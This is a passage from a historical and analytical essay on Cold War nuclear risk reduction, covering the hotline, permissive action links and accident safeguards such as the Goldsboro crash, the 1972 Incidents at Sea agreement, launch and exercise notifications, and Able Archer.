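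Reassurance is therefore worth most when a false message would be risky to send, for instance because the other side can check it. Soviet ships could see where the American carriers were, so Johnson's statement about them was credible. Kosygin had much less reason to accept Johnson's assurances about what Israel would do next. A 2014 report from the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Miller, argues that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved. This is a little overstated, because a leader can believe a checkable fact from someone he distrusts. But the sceptics are right that a government planning an attack could use the hotline to deceive.

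Miller argues that Kosygin's threat of 10 June shows the hotline intensifying a crisis. It did at that moment, but Moscow could also threaten by other means. It had issued a veiled public warning the evening before, and a Soviet intelligence officer had warned an American official in May. A threat can still work if it arrives a few hours late, while an explanation of aircraft already in the air may come too late. The hotline was therefore probably more useful for reassurance than for threats, although parallel notices went through the embassies, so it may have sped up even the Liberty message by only some hours.

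Speed also limits the hotline's usefulness. The first exchange of June 1967 took 70 minutes, more than twice the flight time of a land-based missile. E-mail has removed the typing delay, but leaders still need time to translate, consult and decide. The hotline suits crises that unfold over hours or days much better than a false alarm under launch on warning. Electrospaces reports that the line apparently was not used during the false alarm of November 1979.

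Both leaders must also be willing to write and to answer. North Korea stopped answering its lines to the South in February 2016, when relations worsened, and did not resume until January 2018. Schelling thought communication would be essential for stopping an unintended nuclear war, but the equipment may not survive once a war has begun. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the hotline might not outlast "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Desmond Ball, who studied the system in 1991, agreed that it was not designed to work in a war.

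Miller accepts most of these criticisms and still calls the hotline "an insurance policy worth having". Its low cost supports his view. Technical and language support for the American satellite station, which also serves other government links, cost $8.4 million over five years, or about $1.7 million a year. If the whole American side costs ten times that, and a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, then lowering the yearly risk by just one in a million would prevent 100 expected deaths a year at about $170,000 each. Nobody knows whether the hotline lowers the risk by more than that, so it could be worth its cost and still barely change the yearly risk.

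## Locks and safety devices on nuclear weapons

American engineers treated unauthorised use and accidental explosion as separate problems. To stop a pilot or anyone else from using a weapon without orders, they built a coded lock called the permissive action link. To prevent an explosion in a crash or fire, they built switches and barriers that keep stray electricity away from the detonators. Both kinds of device have to leave the weapon usable, because the official American rule, given in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, is that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise.

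### American weapons in allied hands

The United States kept nuclear weapons across Western Europe because an army large enough to stop a Soviet invasion was politically infeasible. Some of the weapons were for allied aircraft kept ready to take off at short notice. American law left the decision to use them to the president, but the congressional committee on atomic energy doubted that he had this control in practice. It asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a repost of a National Security Archive collection.

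Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) lists other worries. Greece and Turkey were both American allies but hated each other, and in 1974 the army and air force of one of them apparently had a standoff over American weapons. Some people also worried about American officers. General Thomas Power ran the bomber command, and one of his deputies recalled fearing that Power "was not stable".

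In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a lone deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle, and make the weapons useless to anyone who seized them. Wiesner thought existing precautions dealt with the lone individual, at least in part. He thought that to defeat a thief with time to work on a weapon, engineers would have to make it destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

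On 6 June 1962, Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). That option covered every weapon assigned to American and allied NATO forces in Europe, including those in Britain and on carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and be finished by August 1964. In March 1963 the project received the highest national priority, according to a listing in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

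### What the lock blocks

Under Wiesner's plan, bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electro-mechanical device that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily take this device. Technicians would cover the arming-plug sockets on those bombs with mechanical combination locks, and crews would store the plugs in self-destructing safes. Short-range missiles and artillery shells would also rely on the safes.

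The workings of later locks are secret. Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, relied on public documents and says he knows nothing definite. His best guess is that the lock interrupts the high-voltage path to the detonators and sits behind a tamper-resistant skin. He quotes a weapons designer who described bypassing a lock as very difficult. A skilled person could bypass the early types with difficulty, but apparently not the newest one.

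Newer locks contain a microprocessor and take a code of six or 12 digits. Too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently. Without that limit, a machine trying one code every second could get through all million six-digit codes in under 12 days. If the lock allowed ten tries (an invented figure), a thief guessing a six-digit code at random would have one chance in 100,000. The lock also accepts separate codes for disarming, testing and changing the code. Different groups of weapons can have different arming codes, so a headquarters can release some weapons and leave the rest locked.

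According to Bellovin, the card in the president's pocket and the papers in the briefcase hold codes that prove an order is genuine, not the codes that unlock the weapons. Air bases hold the unlock codes in encrypted form, and Bellovin suggests that the message authorising an attack could include the key to decrypt them.

How much control the lock gives depends on who holds the code. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. In an emergency, headquarters could give the code to those officers and restore the readiness that existed before the locks. He meant this to reassure commanders who feared delay, but it also meant that a government could install every lock and still leave control almost unchanged.

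### The forces that waited

The armed forces strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that the devices would fail in a war. Bellovin thinks the generals eventually accepted the locks because they could then place weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. If so, the more dangerous positions offset some of the safety that the locks added.

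| Weapons | Progress of the locks |
|---|---|
| NATO weapons in Europe | Ordered in June 1962; some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974 |
| Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile | Left out of the 1962 plan because of its size |
| Long-range missiles based in the United States | Controls in place by 1974 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | Control system added by 1997 |

Even in 1981, half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). American submarines went without locks for about 35 years, although Soviet submarine captains had called for nuclear torpedoes in October 1962. The navy had a serious reason to resist locks. A crew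 that has lost contact with its headquarters is the most likely to act alone, but a lock would also leave that crew unable to fire if it didn't have the code.

The Minuteman controls may have given no real protection for years. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the bomber command, which also ran the missiles, had set the unlocking codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said this was done so that a missing code could not delay a launch. Bellovin repeats the claim. The Air Force denied it to Congress in 2014, saying that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had worked with the system, while the Air Force had records that outsiders cannot check and a reputation to protect. The dispute remains open. If Blair was right, the barrier to an unauthorised launch in those years was the need for several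 officers to act together.

### Authority given in advance

A lock controlled from Washington conflicts with an earlier decision by President Eisenhower. On 22 May 1957 he authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him. The National Security Archive (2001) published the instructions, which officials revised until May 1960. The commanders covered included the heads of the bomber command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. A commander who had no time or no means to reach the president could act if the United States came under nuclear attack, or if a major American force abroad faced a major assault. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

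For forces abroad, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attack. If Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" and tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the text. He accepted the remaining risk because he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

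A commander who fired nuclear weapons under this advance authority would have been following a legal order, so the launch would not have been unauthorised. The danger was that the commander might misjudge what was happening when the president could not correct the mistake. Locks could have prevented a mistaken launch only if someone else held the codes, but then an attack that destroyed Washington might also have destroyed the ability to retaliate. A government that wants advance authority to work has to give commanders the codes too.

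### Goldsboro, step by step

Crews guarded against accidental nuclear explosions in early weapons by keeping the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, and says the early ones posed no risk of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon. This made the weapon quicker to use, but it meant that switches had to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

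The two bombs that fell near Goldsboro in January 1961 were of this sealed type, each with the force of about four million tons of TNT. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) reconstructs the sequence from a Sandia film and a 1987 safety review. A pin in each bomb kept its internal power off. The pin had to be pulled out sideways, which the crew could do from the cockpit with a cord. As the aircraft broke up, its weapons bay twisted and pulled the pin from one bomb. The bomb's fall then drew out a cable and switched on its power. Pressure switches responded to the falling altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries activated. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

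The signal did not reach the detonators because the ready-safe switch, which the crew operated from the cockpit, was still on "safe". That switch needed only a 28-volt signal to move. Weaver explains that a short circuit in a damaged aircraft could supply one, and that crew members had sometimes moved such switches by bumping the control or fiddling with it when bored. Sandia's engineers knew of some 30 cases in which the switch had operated inadvertently. Calculating a failure rate for the night of the crash from those cases would require knowing how many flights they came from. The 1987 review records that the other bomb's conventional explosives went off on impact, but Weaver writes that the bomb broke apart without exploding.

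The Goldsboro crash showed that several safety devices on a bomb can fail together. Parker Jones, the Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, listed four on the bomb. If each would fail in one accident out of a hundred, independently of the others, all four would fail in one accident out of 100 million. But a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one that a crew drops on purpose, and the breakup and fall at Goldsboro defeated three of the devices. Only one switch still protected against a detonation, and in this example it would fail in one accident out of a hundred.

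### One in a million, given the accident

Military officials told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was practically impossible, but one of their own studies estimated a one-in-five chance each decade of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion if the weapons were on aircraft. That is about 2.2% a year, some 2,000 times the limit recommended in another of their studies: one such explosion in 100,000 years.

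Part of the trouble was that agencies measured different things. Some gave the risk per weapon and others for the whole arsenal, and some included the chance of a crash while others assumed one had happened. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set standards that still apply in essentially the same form:

- In normal storage and handling, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
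- In an accident such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as a bullet or a fire might make it do, the probability of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million. Engineers call this one-point safety, and the present rule counts anything above the force of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear explosion.

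If there are three accidents a year and each has a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the yearly chance of an accidental explosion is 0.0003%. If the weapons relied on a switch that fails one time in a hundred, the yearly chance would be 3%.

To be 95% confident that an accident had no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, engineers would have to put about three million weapons through accidents without one such explosion. Testing on that scale was impossible, so a new safety group at Sandia studied how parts fail. It found that many old assumptions were false. Fire could melt circuit boards and form new electrical connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching. The group filled a room with burned boards to show visiting officials.

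The resulting design puts the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that blocks electricity. Power can enter only through strong links, which are tough switches that block it until they receive one particular pattern of long and short pulses. A modern weapon has two, with different patterns, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. One requires a pattern that a person must enter, because the weapon does not store it. The other lets power through when sensors detect the motion of a real flight to the target, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and return.

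Bellovin describes a pattern of 24 binary digits, one of about 16.8 million possible, and a switch that locks up after one wrong digit. The pattern is meant to be one that lightning or a short circuit will not produce by chance. It need not be secret, unlike the code of a permissive action link.

A strong link would fail in a hot enough fire, so engineers place a weak link inside the barrier. This is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that breaks at a lower temperature or force than the strong link. By the time the strong link fails, the weapon can no longer detonate. Much of the safety gain over the Goldsboro bomb comes from this arrangement, because the weapon becomes safer as the damage gets worse, and engineers don't have to foresee the exact accident.

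The improvements came slowly. Weaver writes that urgent changes routinely waited years, sometimes decades, for approval and money. *Nuclear weapon safety* reports a panel's conclusion that most weapons then in the arsenal would need modification or retirement to meet modern criteria. The Defense Department now states that every American warhead meets them. Meanwhile the armed forces had reduced the opportunities for an accident by ending routine patrols with nuclear weapons in January 1968, the day after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The last American accident that Weaver lists happened in a missile silo in 1980. For the first years after 1968, keeping the bombs on the ground probably did more to prevent accidents than the new switches, because few weapons had them yet.

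### Always against never

In the late 1950s the Army resisted extra switches on missile warheads because any device that can block a mistaken detonation can also block an ordered one. This objection is weak where failures are independent, since planners can allow for a switch that spoils one weapon in a thousand. A lock that needs a transmitted code poses a more serious problem, because one broken communication link could disable hundreds of weapons at once. Wiesner accepted this point but answered that any system able to transmit an order to fire could also transmit the code.

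The military still measures the "always" side. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) explains that a 2020 Strategic Command instruction includes, as a form of reliability, the chance that crews receive a valid launch message and carry it out. An officer's hesitation over a genuine order therefore counts as a system fault.

### Helping the other side

American locks did not make Soviet weapons any safer. In January 1963 Robert McNamara told a meeting in Washington that the United States was spending millions to prevent an accidental launch and still could not rule one out. He added that the Soviets were probably spending less. A Soviet accident could have killed Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help prevent one.

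Bellovin reports that the United States offered the lock technology to Moscow in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people." The military, the KGB and a political officer shared control. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) instead treats the locks as a case of successful Cold War cooperation. Both accounts could be right if Moscow took an interest in the idea but turned down the hardware.

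Sharing is also risky, because a full explanation of a lock may reveal how the weapon around it works, and a rival with safer weapons may deploy them more boldly, as the American generals did. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether such help succeeds depends largely on how complicated the technology is. One side can explain a simple idea in a talk or a document, but specialists have to work together to pass on the know-how for a complex device, which is hard to arrange unless the two countries' experts already trust each other. RAND also stresses earlier contact between experts, though it thinks that for AI, exchanging risk-management procedures or incident reports may be safer than technical help.

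By this argument, the outlook with China is poor. China asked for the lock technology in the 1990s, according to Bellovin. Rivalry has since derailed official American-Chinese work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026), although experts from the two countries met near Beijing in July 2026.

### A valid order given in error

The locks are most effective before a president has authorised the use of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that tight control does not allow. Once crews have the codes, preventing an unauthorised launch depends on their discipline rather than on the locks.

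None of these devices can stop a launch that a president orders by mistake. If a false alarm convinces a president that missiles are on the way, and the president decides to launch on warning, the order is genuine, so the crews receive the codes and the locks open. An officer enters the pattern that signals human intent, the missile flies its normal path, and both strong links close the circuit. A better lock would not help, and a more reliable chain of command would leave fewer chances for someone like Arkhipov to object. The error has to be caught before the president gives the order, which requires better evidence about whether an attack is under way or more time to check it.

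## Rules for encounters at sea and advance notice of tests and exercises

A leader who fires by mistake has usually seen something that looks like an attack, and peacetime military activity can look like one. Bomber crews simulate attacks on real ships, and test missiles launch from the same kinds of launcher as armed ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop some of the threatening behaviour at sea. Neither would give up missile tests or large exercises, so they agreed to announce many of them beforehand.

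### Collisions and mock attacks

In the first years of the Cold War, the clashes were mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to find radars. More than 100 American and Soviet airmen died in these encounters between 1945 and 1960, according to a history by David Winkler discussed in Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018). Satellites then took over much of this work, and the clashes moved to the sea. Unarmed Soviet navy trawlers full of listening equipment followed American carriers and often steered dangerously. Jared McKinney's review *Incidents at Sea* (2019) points out that a collision with an unarmed ship could escalate only so far. By the late 1960s, however, Soviet warships were doing the same thing.

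An aircraft carrier normally holds a steady course into the wind while it launches and lands aircraft, so an opposing ship could stop the flying by cutting across its path. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker tried to keep Soviet warships away from the carrier Hornet in the Sea of Japan, and collided with them. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) dates this to 1968. A worse accident happened on 25 May 1968, when a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes by the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

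Crews also rehearsed attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side's ships or flying straight at them. A rehearsal looks like a real attack to the target's crew until the last moment. A jet at 500 knots covers five nautical miles in 36 seconds. Current American rules of engagement oblige a captain to act in self-defence against "demonstrated hostile intent", and Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, asks when a fast, low pass meets that standard.

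Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, after a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier Ark Royal. Redden and Saunders (2012) argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that an agreement had become possible because both governments worried that an incident could escalate, both navies now spied on each other in similar ways, and relations were improving. McKinney adds that the Soviets seem to have feared rash acts by their own young and inexperienced officers. Naval staffs settled the text in only two nine-day sessions, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

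### What the 1972 agreement requires

John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules are these:

- Ships operating near each other stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and do not hinder the other side's formations or its launching and landing of aircraft.
- A ship watching another keeps its distance and does not embarrass or endanger it.
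- Neither side simulates attacks on the other's ships or aircraft. Ships do not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, and aircraft do not perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships in sight of each other signal their intentions in agreed codes.
- Each side announces activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.

A May 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant and other non-military ships. The agreement also required both navies to follow the international collision rules, which did not come into general force until 1977.

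Some of these rules seem to respond to the events of October 1962. They would have required the destroyers around the submarine B-59 to keep their searchlights off, and would have given both sides a common code. But the agreement covers submarines poorly. Ships exercising with a submerged submarine must show a signal, but Smith writes that, at American insistence, no rules govern how submarines behave towards each other. American submarines were trailing Soviet ones, and rules would have required the United States to admit where its submarines were. The trailing continued after the Cold War, and in February 1992 the American submarine Baton Rouge collided with a Russian one near Murmansk.

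The agreement contains no minimum distances. The Soviets wanted them, but the Americans refused, preferring general duties of good seamanship. According to Moss, the two sides could agree on a text only because Moscow gave way on the understanding that they could return to the question. In 2016 a Russian admiral was still complaining about the omission. Moss favours fixed distances, at least for aircraft, because radar and satellite navigation now make a breach easy to prove. With a fixed distance, though, pilots would know exactly how close they may come, and some would come that close every time.

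### Admirals complain to admirals

A navy with a complaint takes it to the other side's naval attaché, and delegations led by naval officers meet every year to review disputed cases. Before the first such meeting, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation to be completely honest and to accept that the Russians might be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage and Admiral Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of his visit telling people how honest Weinel was. Winkler tells the story in *Trust Began with a Lie* as the start of a working relationship.

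Secrecy helped these meetings more than jokes did. American officials marked the papers for American and Soviet eyes only, and neither side briefed the press on individual cases. A 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral concede that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. An admiral can admit that far more easily in private than after his government has publicly denied it. Winkler reports in his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, that this channel changed the two navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did.

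Both sides changed some of their practices in response to complaints from the other. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a yearly meeting. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets objected.

### Did incidents become rarer?

Most writers think the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked, though the figures behind this judgement are poor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". That year the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published an article about the agreement titled "A Quiet Success for Arms Control".

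| Figures | Before the agreement | After it | What they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear Admiral Eric McVadon, cited by Pedrozo | 100 a year | 40 a year, two years after it took effect | "Incidents", with no definition given |
| Winkler's lists, as his reviewer Charles Bogart reports them | Some 250 from 1945 to 1972, about nine a year | Over 300 from 1972 to 2016, about seven a year | Encounters with the Soviets and their clients before 1972; reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies after it |

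These figures can't be counts of the same thing, because at 100 a year the navies would have reached Winkler's whole pre-1972 total in two and a half years. Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, does not say what made an encounter serious enough for the list. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) defines an incident as any event in a naval ship's operations that endangered people, the ship or the environment, or would have done so if nobody had corrected it, which leaves a lot to the judgment of the person filling in the report. The agreement also gave officers more reason to report near-collisions, since an admiral could use the reports at the next meeting, so the counts would understate any real fall. But they could also overstate the agreement's effect, because relations were improving in 1972 and the navies might have calmed down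 for a while without it. McKinney also complains that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so nobody has compared a Soviet count with the American ones.

Suppose the fall from 100 to 40 incidents a year is real, and suppose (these numbers are invented) that one incident in 10,000 leads to shooting and one shooting in 50 leads to a nuclear catastrophe. The yearly risk from this route then falls from 0.02% to 0.008%. That would be a good result for a yearly meeting, but it would barely change a total risk of 1%. The calculation also treats all incidents alike, though a collision during a war scare is surely as dangerous as dozens in a quiet summer. The agreement's record in bad years is therefore better evidence of its effect on risk than the yearly totals.

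### Bad years

During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, supporting opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them and partly credits the agreement.

The yearly meeting came under pressure after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans counted eight Soviet violations against the Harlan County, a ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the May meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was where the United States was supposed to get redress for such violations, and the delegation went to Moscow. Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the Americans refused the usual parties outside the capital, while the Soviet officers kept pointing out that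 their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The clearest case came in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner west of Sakhalin. Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck, and the United States protested through the agreement's channel. The American fleet commander, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled the message as "cut it out" and added, "and they did". One episode told by one side is thin evidence, but it shows a protest followed by a change in behaviour. Détente can't explain the change, because relations were getting worse at the time.

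An American veteran of the talks thought that the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it gave the navy prestige as the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. If so, the agreement had supporters in the Soviet armed forces. The American side was less protective of it in 1985, when the defence secretary delayed the yearly meeting for six months because a Soviet soldier had killed an American officer in East Germany.

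Despite the agreement, two Soviet ships deliberately rammed the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron off Crimea on 12 February 1988. The American ships had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they do no harm. The 1972 rules apply on the high seas, so they did not settle who was in the right. The next yearly meeting helped. There the American admiral, Henry Mustin, agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative, and he then advised Washington to back off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union accepted the right of passage, and the United States indicated that it no longer needed to assert that right there.

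The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities gave land and air forces their own rules that June, covering accidental border crossings, dangerous use of lasers, and jamming of command networks. CISSM's *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* judges the 1972 agreement to be largely successful after more than four decades, though it has deficiencies.

### The version with China

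The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, reaffirmed a regional code of ship-to-ship signals in 2014, and added written rules of behaviour for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015. Together these now contain most of what the 1972 agreement does, but their record is much worse than that agreement's. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped abruptly in front of it. The Washington Times (2023) reported a Pentagon count of more than 180 incidents with American aircraft since 2021, more than in the decade before.

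Redden and Saunders attribute dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces to China's aims rather than to faults in the rules. China regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, and it harasses the ships and aircraft to make sending them riskier. A rule against dangerous manoeuvres does little to stop a country that creates danger deliberately. By 1972 the Soviet Union had no such motive, because its own ships were spying off foreign coasts and needed the same freedom.

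Relations with China differ from those with the Soviet Union in other ways. The 1972 agreement binds navies, but Pedrozo notes that fisheries and oceanographic agencies carried out most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009. Both governments now publish accusations and video, so admirals can no longer admit faults quietly. China has also repeatedly broken off military talks, usually over Taiwan, while the American and Soviet navies kept meeting through the early 1980s. The Naval Institute article argues that a new agreement would carry more weight in Beijing if it were signed on behalf of both governments and not just their defence ministries. Pedrozo opposes a new agreement, partly because it would raise the standing of the Chinese navy and win it a larger budget. His comparison of the fleets dates from 2012, when China had no aircraft carrier in service, and is now out of date.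 A government-level agreement would not resolve the continuing disagreement over coastal waters.

### Notice of accidents and launches

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 was the first to make notice a general duty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government promises to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If an incident involving one of its weapons might lead to a detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, it must tell the other side at once and try to make the weapon harmless. It must also report unidentified objects on its warning screens, or interference with the warning system, if these could create such a risk. It must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the direction of the other country. The two governments use the hotline for urgent messages.

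Most of these duties depend on a government's own judgement that there is a risk of war, and a government in trouble may prefer to keep quiet until it is sure. After an explosion on the Soviet missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic in October 1986, Gorbachev did tell Reagan and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The duty to announce launches did not apply to Soviet long-range missiles that stayed within Soviet territory, as they usually did, flying from ranges in the west of the country to the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east.

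### Notice of exercises in Europe

In Europe, the worry was that a large army exercise could be the start of an invasion, since both put troops, fuel and ammunition in the field. In 1968, Warsaw Pact armies held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it.

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975, asked each state to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The request applied only up to 250 kilometres inside the Soviet Union. States could choose whether to invite observers, and none had a right to check whether others complied. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise called Zapad without giving the number of troops, which was about 100,000. The United States called this a breach but could do nothing more.

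The Stockholm Document of September 1986 fixed much of this. It covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals and required 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The host had to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. Each November, states published a calendar of the coming year's exercises, and they had to list exercises with more than 75,000 troops two years ahead. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the other state could refuse only if it had already accepted three that year. It had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk in August 1987, the first inspection of its kind on Soviet soil.

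Inspection matters because an attacker can also announce an exercise. Russia had announced joint exercises in Belarus in February 2022, and some of the forces gathered there invaded Ukraine. A notice, like a hotline message, is more reassuring if the other side can check it. Inspectors can see whether the units have brought field hospitals and live ammunition, and whether they go home on the announced day. The rules had one serious gap, which was that they required no advance notice if commanders called an exercise without warning their own troops. Russia later made heavy use of such snap exercises.

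### Able Archer

Neither set of rules would have covered NATO's exercise Able Archer, held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff sent messages to rehearse the procedures for requesting and releasing nuclear weapons. Hardly any troops moved, so a threshold based on numbers of soldiers and tanks did not apply. Yet to an eavesdropper, the exercise was more alarming than an armoured division on the move.

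The exercise came at a bad time. The Soviet Union had shot down the airliner ten weeks before, American medium-range missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and since 1981 the KGB had had its officers abroad looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for the British, said that during the exercise Moscow sent its stations an urgent but false report of an alert at American bases. According to American intelligence, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert and some loaded nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

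Historians still disagree about how frightened Moscow was. In a secret estimate in May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was for show. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, called this estimate too complacent and found that the United States might unwittingly have put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, working from Eastern bloc archives, has since argued that the war scare never happened. He points out that Soviet intelligence knew the yearly exercise well and that the leadership did not behave as if it expected an attack.

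The alert of the Soviet air units seems well supported and is hard to explain as theatre, since Moscow did not publicise it. But armies often raise their readiness during a rival's exercises, and a precaution by air commanders does not show that the Politburo was close to a decision. Able Archer was probably less dangerous than October 1962. Perroots's restraint still mattered, because an American alert would have given the Soviet units a much better reason for theirs.

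### Centres for sending notices

After 1983 the American senators John Warner, who had signed the 1972 agreement, and Sam Nunn pushed for a permanent office in each capital to handle such information. The two governments agreed on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987, and the centres opened the following spring, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Staff work around the clock and exchange text and images over a dedicated satellite link. They pass standard messages quickly to the people who need them, which leaves the hotline free for leaders, but they do not negotiate or manage crises.

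An agreement of 31 May 1988 requires each side to announce every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, including launches that stay within its own territory. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will fall, and it stays valid for four days in case of delay. For a submarine, the launch area can be as large as a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position.

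A warning crew can check a launch against the advance notice. If the missile rises from the announced place during the announced window and heads for the announced area, it is by far most likely a test. A government could use a false notice to disguise one hostile missile, but not the hundreds it would need to destroy the other side's forces. Radar will also show if the missile leaves the announced path.

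Notice of strategic exercises is much more limited. A September 1989 agreement requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. This agreement would not have covered Able Archer either.

It is harder to tell whether advance notice lowers the risk than whether the naval rules do, because a false alarm that a notice prevented leaves no record. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) says that studies devoted to launch notices are relatively rare. The best evidence comes from a case in which a notice failed.

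### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,450 kilometres, higher than earlier rockets from the site. The crew of a Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected the rocket and thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners had long feared that a single such missile might explode high above the country and blind the radars just before a larger attack.

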